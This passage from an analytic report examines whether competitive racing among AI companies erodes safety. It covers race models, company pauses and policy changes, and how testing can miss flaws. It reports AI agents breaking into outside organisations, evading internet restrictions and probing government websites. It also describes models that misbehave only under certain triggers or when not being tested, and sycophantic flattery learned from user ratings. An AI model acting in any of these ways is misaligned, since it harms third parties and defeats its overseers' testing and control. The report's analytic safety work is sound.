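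*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Devoting more resources to speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Devoting more to safety makes AGI less likely to cause catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause catastrophe once it arrives.

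In the model, each company also expects to gain from AGI as long as the number of companies stays below a critical market size. Above that size, AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, but they race anyway. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

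A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it and nothing to the others, and there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 100. Two equally matched companies each expect to gain 37.5 from the prize (half of 75% of 100) and lose 25 from catastrophe, for a net gain of 12.5. With four companies, each expects only 18.75 from the prize, which leaves a net loss of 6.25. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that leaves while the others carry on still expects to lose 25 from catastrophe and has no chance of the prize, so it stays in the race, where its expected loss is only 6.25.

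The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so making the catastrophe worse would not change the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar trap using a model of when to make an irreversible investment. In the model's "suicide region", competitive pressure makes companies invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Its results apply to races with a shared risk of catastrophe, a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who comes later.

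My example would come out differently if one company's departure made everyone much safer.

Leaving would be the better choice if it cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to below 6.25%. That is unlikely when several capable rivals remain, and more plausible when the company leaving is far ahead of the rest. The example also assumes that the risk stays the same as companies join, but in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having more companies also raises the risk.

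Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of companies is below the critical size, it also makes catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that size, it makes catastrophe more likely. A rich company with few rivals might therefore reach AGI sooner and still be safer, which qualifies Vipra and Korinek's worry that monopoly profits would speed up dangerous development.

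A company in such a race has a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that companies may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. Vipra and Korinek were more suspicious when the heads of Google and OpenAI asked for regulation in 2023. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so new rules may protect the leaders from competitors. A company's request for regulation is therefore poor evidence of whether it wants to escape the race or keep its lead.

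### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the pressure to race into parts. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, while its safety effort stays fixed. Gan interprets the danger as misalignment, so the model directly tests the logic of the bridging argument.

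Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also means spending longer with dangerous systems. The value of a month is the net reduction in hazard if every company takes one month longer. A racing company accepts the extra month only if this value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of companies.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or what a company gains by receiving its profits a month sooner. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
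- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π is the contest prize as a share of the industry's total value at the end of the period. Gan assumes one half. The companies share the other half equally, whoever wins.

With three companies, arriving a month early raises one company's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%. Given the size of the prize, that adds 2.5% to the value the company expects to receive. Discounting adds another 0.25%, so arriving a month early is worth 2.75% in total. A company that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that the whole industry would remove by slowing down together. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the safety benefit of the whole industry delaying by a month is worth at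 least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

This total consists of 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. Under a common rule, all the companies slow down together and none falls behind, so only the 0.25 remains. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a month worth 8.3% would lower it to about 73%, which racing companies would only just accept.

| | Minimum value of a month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
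|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three companies, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two companies racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The extreme shares of computing power show how simplified the model is. Four racing companies devote 95% to capability and the fixed 5% to safety, leaving nothing for customers, which is possible only because the model omits the revenue companies earn during the race. Under the common rule, a 0.06% share is enough to finish within six years only because Gan assumes total computing power doubles every six months.

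The contest term, κ(N − 1)π, is zero if there is only one company or no prize, so it adds to the race only when there is both competition and something to win. A smaller prize also slows the race. If Gan reduces the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's value and keeps κ the same, three companies spend only 8% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

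The effect of extra companies depends on whether the hazard is fixed for the whole industry or for each company's system. In the table, the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same as companies join, so each company accounts for a smaller share of it. If each company's system carries a fixed hazard instead, the contest term is largest with three companies, and a fourth does not necessarily make the others hurry. Total risk still rises with each added company in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one to five companies.

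### Why the contest's share has no single value

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls to 12%. That drop is 91% as large as the one from the common rule, so by this measure the prize explains nearly all of the reduction.

The answer changes if the hazard externality is removed first, so that each company counts all the damage its own speed does to the industry but still competes for the prize. Each company then needs a month to be worth only 2.75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the contest next closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the damage is three times as responsive to the prize. The average over both orders is 65%, but that is a convention for dividing up a joint effect.

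The contest also matters less when the danger is lower. If Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when this is done first and 20% when it is done second, an average of 44%. The minimum value of a month for a racing company then falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. Below a chance of about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to explain why companies race, because even without the contest they would make companies go faster than Gan assumes they do. Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

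The 50% research share and the full-speed catastrophe probabilities of 75% and 25% are inputs to Gan's model. Gan took the 75% and the 18-month period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and chose κ so that the model would reproduce that share. The 7.5 attributed to the contest is therefore what remains after accounting for discounting and the hazard externality. If executives hurry because they think the danger is small or want to beat China, the calculation attributes their hurry to the prize.

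Slowing down helps in the model because safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the companies. The bridging argument makes the same assumption about the time lost to racing. Gan's paper is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. The formula is useful for showing how the forces combine, but the percentages depend too much on assumptions to serve as estimates of the real race.

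### Harm that a monopolist also ignores

If N is 1, only the discount rate remains in Gan's formula, so a monopolist would be as cautious as companies under the common rule. But that rule maximises the companies' combined profits, as a cartel would, and leaves out losses to everyone else. The 6% chance of catastrophe is therefore the risk the industry would choose for its own benefit, and the public might want a much lower risk.

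The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, treats the problem of harm that falls on others separately from competitive pressure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of another person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not. The developer would have the same incentive to ignore that harm if it had no competitors.

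Choi and colleagues compare a monopolist's decision to release a system with the decision that would be best for society. Suppose that a safe system earns the company 1 and gives its customers a benefit worth 1, while an unsafe system does 40 of harm, of which the company has to pay 4. If the company must decide without further testing, it will release the system as long as the chance that it is unsafe is below 20%. Counting the customers' benefit and all the harm, release is better for society only if that chance is below a threshold of just under 5%. Between those two figures, the monopolist, despite having no rivals, releases a system that society would be better off without.

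A monopolist can also be too cautious. If the total harm were only 4 and the company had to pay all of it, society should accept a risk of up to 33%, but the monopolist would still stop at 20% because it ignores its customers' benefit. Vipra and Korinek point to another possible advantage of monopoly. A monopolist tends to sell less than competing companies would, which could limit harms that grow with use.

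When the potential harm is catastrophic, the monopolist is more likely to be too reckless than too cautious, because it can lose no more than its own value. But if AI could also bring equally vast benefits, such as cures for major diseases, the monopolist may ignore most of those too. It would then be too reckless if the harm it ignores is larger, relative to its own possible loss, than the benefit it ignores is relative to its own possible gain, and too cautious if the reverse is true.

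Companies would therefore have some of the incentive to take dangerous risks even without a race. A sole developer could release a system it does not understand because it would keep the profit while others bore most of the harm. Premise 4 of the bridging argument would then hold without premise 3, and corporate incentives would still help to cause misaligned AI.

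## What have AI companies done when safety and speed conflicted?

Premise 3 of the bridging argument is that rival companies push each other to spend less on safety. An episode supports this premise only if a company gave up some safety effort and a rival was part of the reason. A company's own documents are the best evidence of what it promised, and they are most trustworthy when they contain something the company would rather not admit. Named witnesses stake their reputations on what they say. Anonymous witnesses may know more and risk more, but outsiders can't check who they are or what they saw. If timing is the only evidence connecting an episode to a rival, the rival's influence is an inference.

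### Less time for testing

In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later, The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days to look for dangers in new models, when they had once had months. Some testers of o3, a model close to release, had less than a week. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before its release in 2023, and one person who took part said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. According to the newspaper, the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI faced pressure to release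 models quickly and keep its competitive edge.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI agreed that testing took less time and disputed only that it had become worse. Automation helps most with dangers that already have a test, and less with the kind the GPT-4 tester described, which people find by working with a model for weeks. The evidence that the schedule became shorter is good, despite the anonymous sources, because OpenAI confirmed it. The evidence that pressure from rivals was the cause is weaker, because it depends on what those sources believed about their managers' motives.

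Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in late March 2025. It published the model card, a document describing the model's safety tests, about three weeks later. Google had told governments that it would report on the safety of its major models. A Google product head said the company considered the release experimental and had already tested the model. The dates are public and show that Google reported late, but claims that it tested less or hurried because of OpenAI are inferences.

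### Promises with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires before release. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

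This company document explicitly links OpenAI's safeguards to what its rivals do. The clause permits OpenAI to lower a safeguard, but doesn't show that it has lowered one. There is a respectable argument for the clause when the risk is misuse. Someone who wants an AI system's help with a weapon will go to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so once a rival has released an unguarded one, OpenAI's strictness protects fewer people. The argument doesn't extend to misalignment, because a second system pursuing goals of its own adds to the danger from the first, however careless the first developer was.

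Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise, included since 2023, not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

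This episode supports premise 3 more directly than any other case of a company loosening its safety rules. The company changed a safety commitment, gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason, and had nothing to gain in reputation from the change. The new condition also resembles the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Under that condition, a company that is behind or only slightly ahead doesn't have to delay. Some people who want AI development to stop altogether thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old promise, which they considered unworkable from the start, but they also thought the company should answer for breaking it. If they are right, the old promise gave little protection in practice, and the rewrite reduced safety effort less than the change in wording suggests.

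In June 2026, Anthropic offered to pause if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, on the technology blog Tech Trenches, objects to this condition and points out that the offer came three days after the company filed to go public. A company could make such an offer without expecting to pause if it thought at least one rival would refuse. But a company that sincerely wanted to pause, and feared being the only one, would make the same offer.

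### The pauses of August and September

A few weeks later, companies began to slow down without waiting for one another, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's AI newsletter in August that OpenAI's responses included a two-week training pause and more security controls. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model a reward, on models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

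Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In a post at the end of August, it disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were "a good first step" but ad hoc. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify across all the leading companies. He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. This matters more for the bridging argument, because a slowdown improves safety only if the company uses the time to build safeguards.

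OpenAI paused again in September. By its own account, an agent in training had got round restrictions on internet access, and the company suspended other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. At the end of the month, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its leading model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and adds that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

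The evidence for these pauses comes mainly from the companies, which benefit from looking careful. But they had to disclose embarrassing failures to explain the pauses, which makes their accounts more credible. Shelving a finished model was the most expensive of these decisions, because the company had already paid to train it and had customers waiting. A company can still use a model that it withholds from the public.

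### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must "slow down enough to navigate" the most treacherous stretch of AI development safely. He thought stopping altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but announced several steps that Anthropic would take alone.

Anthropic's main measure was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "substantial" in an industry whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would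 extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was transferring more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These transfers moved people to safety work from work that made the models more capable. Amodei reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

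Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research intended to make later models more capable. This rule limits internal use of the model, whereas delaying its release would not. It exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

Anthropic had slowed down at least once before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended the company's record by saying it had held back its Mythos model for four months. He said this gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei has the strongest interest in this claim, but if it is accurate, Anthropic sacrificed more than it did in the November delay. Since February, the company's policy had required a delay only if it held a significant lead. Amodei says it did, so the decision fits the new policy.

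Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the harshest reading of the November announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day on which pretraining starts, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. Customers also didn't have to wait for products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei did pause the general release of new frontier models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as calling this "costly delays". But Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse.

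The blog also noticed that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, the document a company gives to investors before selling them shares. There, Anthropic reported that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month. This makes the delay easier to believe, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also changes the delay's apparent purpose, because the reason given in the prospectus was better protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights are among the company's most valuable property, and a firm that cared only about profit might accept a short delay to keep a competitor or a foreign government from stealing them. The alignment work that Amodei described a month later is harder to explain as a way to protect profit.

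Outsiders have some ways to check. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, and it let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with a complete six-week standstill would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic's delay applies only to pretraining, so it slows progress less than a standstill would.

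### How much longer would the company wait if everyone had to?

In the announcement, Anthropic set its own wait at 14 days, but according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier company. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic thinks waiting another 46 to 76 days would be worthwhile but will not do so alone, and that difference comes close to measuring how much rivals reduce its safety effort.

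There are three reasons to discount the figure. A chief executive can ask for a strict law while expecting Congress not to pass it. The longer wait may also suit future models that can do more of the research themselves, in which case Anthropic might lengthen the wait in its own rule when they arrive. Finally, each day of waiting would add more safety under a law than under a private rule, because a law would also make rivals' systems safer. This last reason is consistent with the race models.

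In Gan's three-company model, a delay that puts one company six weeks further from the finish lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31% and its expected earnings by a little over 3%. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's market value at the end of November, that is more than $40 billion. The figure illustrates why a short delay could look expensive to executives, but Gan's inputs are too uncertain to estimate what Anthropic lost.

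Investors didn't behave as if they had lost anything like that sum. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, a contrast Nolan (2026) noted in the Fortune article *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because the prospectus had revealed a delay five weeks earlier and, as Tech Trenches points out, a large index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy. The sale of shares on 19 November is more informative, because investors who could already read about a delay of more than a month paid $81 billion in the largest public offering on record.

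### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes a business that depends on having a new model, though it gives no simple price for one. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Computing cost $8.95 billion in the same period. A New York Times tally put Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, although some are conditional. Having reserved this much computing power, Anthropic needs future models that bring in far more revenue than today's.

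In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, draws a stronger conclusion from the text. He reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that Anthropic will use its models to build better ones. He reports that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators. The delay announced a month later only partly contradicts this last conclusion, since the company still wants most of the slowdown to be required by law.

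Anthropic's prospectus is less reassuring than Amodei's essay. The company told investors that safety measures could slow its progress in capability relative to competitors and cost it revenue. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

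Lawyers write this part of a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so they list every risk they can think of. An admission there that safety might reduce revenue is therefore weaker evidence than the same admission in a private email. The claim that Anthropic will lose without self-improving AI has the opposite bias, because it helps sell the shares.

Shareholders couldn't easily force Anthropic to hurry. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and a company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements don't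 remove the pressure from a competitor with a better model, so if Anthropic races, shareholder pressure can't be the whole explanation.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models so powerful, and so hard to control in tests, that many staff no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees who knew what a release would involve told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several considered executives out of touch with the danger.

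OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and said the company might hold back even when doing so was expensive.

This evidence is anonymous, and the central fear is a prediction. The companies had not released the models in question on the day Axios published it, so the article records both staff distrust and a decision to wait. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as also losing outside supporters in the safety movement that had helped to create it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and occasionally has no choice because of circumstances.

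### Do the pauses count against the racing argument?

The table grades the main episodes and notes who, if anyone, connected them with competitors.

| Episode | Kind of evidence | Who links it to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens testing, 2025 | Anonymous report; the company confirmed the shorter times | The newspaper and its sources |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards, 2025 | Company document | OpenAI |
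| Google documents Gemini 2.5 Pro late, 2025 | Company documents | Outsiders, by inference |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | Company document and named testimony | Anthropic |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, 2026 | Named testimony | Amodei, as a cost |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause work, August and September 2026 | Company documents | Nobody directly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Press reports and company comment | Nobody directly |
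| Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | Company documents, including a prospectus | Anthropic, as a cost |
| Staff fear that profit will win, 2026 | Anonymous report | Staff, who speak of profit |

The pauses refute the claim that competition leaves companies no choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training without an agreement, and OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. But premise 3 requires only that rivals reduce each company's safety effort below what it would otherwise choose. A company that pauses for two weeks is still racing if it would have paused for two months without rivals.

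Defenders of the racing argument can point out that most of this restraint came late. OpenAI and Anthropic suspended work in August after their models had already broken into other organisations, and OpenAI's September pause followed further misbehaviour. The pauses were also short, and some covered only part of the work. Companies that had spent too little on prevention would be expected to act this way, but so would an unhurried company that had misjudged its safeguards. Engineers in industries without a race also stop the machinery after an accident. The pauses therefore provide little evidence for one explanation over the other. The companies' reasons for restarting would be better evidence. Resuming training because a rival was catching up, rather than because the fault had been fixed, would suggest racing.

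Self-interest explains the timing better than either side's account. The July break-in harmed an outsider, but it also hurt OpenAI by embarrassing the company, inviting official scrutiny and giving customers a reason to worry about what its agents might do on their networks. That was enough reason for OpenAI to become more careful without anyone's values changing, although some executives' views may have changed too.

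If this explanation is right, companies will restrain themselves most where harm is sudden, public and easy to trace to them. The record so far fits, since the pauses followed break-ins and much of Anthropic's delay concerned the security of its own weights. Companies should restrain themselves least where customers notice nothing, as in the search for rare, well-hidden faults. The Mythos hold and Anthropic's work on alignment are the best evidence against this pessimistic explanation, because neither responded to a public failure of the model concerned.

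In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies gain more from stopping when their rivals stop too. The incidents may also have made stopping less risky in this way, because in August each leading company had reason to expect the other to be distracted by repairs. Neither company has said that it reasoned this way. If this mechanism played a part, the summer's restraint would be hard to repeat when only one company has had an accident.

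In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute, but he also claimed that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". Two months later he called that race "very real". He has little to gain from exaggerating the pressure on his own judgement, except that it strengthens his case for rules that bind his competitors.

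### What outside reviewers can add

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk, but it does not quantify the effect of that pressure. It also counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A company can face this pressure and still publish a framework, as OpenAI did when it published one with an exception for rivals.

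The AI Safety Index is meant to compare companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on advanced AI, collects evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the overall grade is an average of these grades. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators and covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control.

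These grades predate the pauses of 2026, and they measure what companies disclose as well as what they do, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score badly. All eight companies compete in the same industry, yet their grades differ considerably, so competition alone can't determine how much effort a company puts into safety. The highest grades also went to companies near the front of the race, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues predict from their selection argument that careful developers fall behind. Richer companies may be better able to afford safety work, as the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would imply when rivals are few. Comparing the companies can't show how they would all behave if the race ended, because all eight were in it.

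OpenAI's own history is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's success led its largest competitors to rush out a response, and spent about six months on safety before releasing the model. By April 2025, when OpenAI had several close rivals, some testers had only days. Premise 3 predicts this pattern. But over the same period OpenAI also automated many tests, gained experience with earlier models, and began releasing models more often, with smaller changes between them. Any of these changes would have shortened testing even at a company with no competitors.

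Leaks and announcements are also a biased sample, because employees rarely go to a newspaper when testing has gone well and companies rarely publicize the tests they skipped. The size of the effect would be easier to estimate from routine internal records that outsiders mostly lack, such as the planned and actual length of each round of testing, the faults still unresolved at launch, and the dates on which managers learned of a rival's plans. An embedded evaluator could collect these records for every release, including those where nothing went wrong.

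## How could commercial pressure make an AI system misaligned?

Most versions of the argument that profit-driven racing leads to misaligned AI don't explain what causes the unwanted behaviour. Hurried release means less testing, but less testing doesn't give a model a bad goal, just as a shorter inspection doesn't crack an aircraft's wing.

Commercial pressure could contribute to misalignment in three ways. A company may release a system before anyone has found its flaws. It may train the system on a measure of what sells, which can also reward behaviour that nobody intended. Or it may use a training method that makes the system more capable but whose side effects nobody understands yet.

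A training signal based on sales or popularity can produce a flaw that would not otherwise exist. But when testing misses a flaw, or a poorly understood method creates one, the flaw doesn't depend on a commercial goal, and a rushed developer only fails to remove it. One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine a developer with no rivals and nothing to sell that uses the same method. If its system would behave the same way, the profit motive didn't produce the behaviour, although more time might have helped remove it.

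Some flaws are also more relevant to loss of control than others. A chatbot that flatters its users is a bad product, but its maker can withdraw it. A system that sabotages a monitor is more worrying because it would be harder to correct or stop.

### Flaws that testing misses

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 10,000 uses, so that its failure rate p is 0.0001. A single test shows nothing wrong with a probability of 1 − p, and n independent tests all show nothing wrong with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

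1 − (1 − p)^n

which is about 10% for 1,000 tests and 95% for 30,000.

| The model fails once in | Chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 tests | Chance in 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uses | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 uses | 10% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 uses | 0.1% | 3% |

Haste makes the most difference in the middle row, because a company will find the common flaw and probably miss the rarest one whether or not it hurries. Any one user would rarely see a failure at the middle rate, but the public as a whole would see many. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If each of them had asked one question a week, a model that failed once in 10,000 uses would have failed 50,000 times a week.

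A team that runs 30,000 tests in six months would run about 1,150 in one week at the same pace, and its chance of seeing the failure would fall from 95% to 11%. Automation could make up for the lost time by running the tests 26 times as fast, but only if the software can detect the failure. If it detects half of the failures, the chance of detecting at least one in 30,000 tests drops to 78%.

More tests don't help if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The p in the formula is the failure rate under test conditions. If the model never fails in a situation that looks like a test, p is zero, and a million tests will find no failures, however often the model fails for customers.

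This can happen without any plan to deceive the testers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

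Dubiński and colleagues got a stronger effect with insecure computer code, which earlier research had shown can make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 22% were misaligned with insecure code making up only 20% of the mixture. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled code.

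A tester who asked the recipe model 50 questions about fishing would have a 99% chance of finding its flaw. The variety of the tests matters more than their number, and thinking of the right situation takes time. If a model can tell tests in general from real use, testers also have to disguise their tests, study the model's internal workings or monitor it after release.

A non-commercial developer that trained on the same recipes would get the same model. The researchers chose bad data on purpose, so their experiments show that standard tests can miss misalignment, but they do not show that commercial models are misaligned. Answers to a bored traveller are not evidence of loss of control either, but a dangerous system could also pass every standard test and reach the public.

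### Training a model to please

A company that wants a popular model can train it partly for popularity. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and described the consequences in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

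Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable figures and its testers' impressions, and it released the update because users liked it.

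The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said the launch was the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics looked good.

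The flattery was misalignment because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. A larger trial with users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the bad update, because the trial measured whether people liked the model, and the new training signal rewarded responses that people liked.

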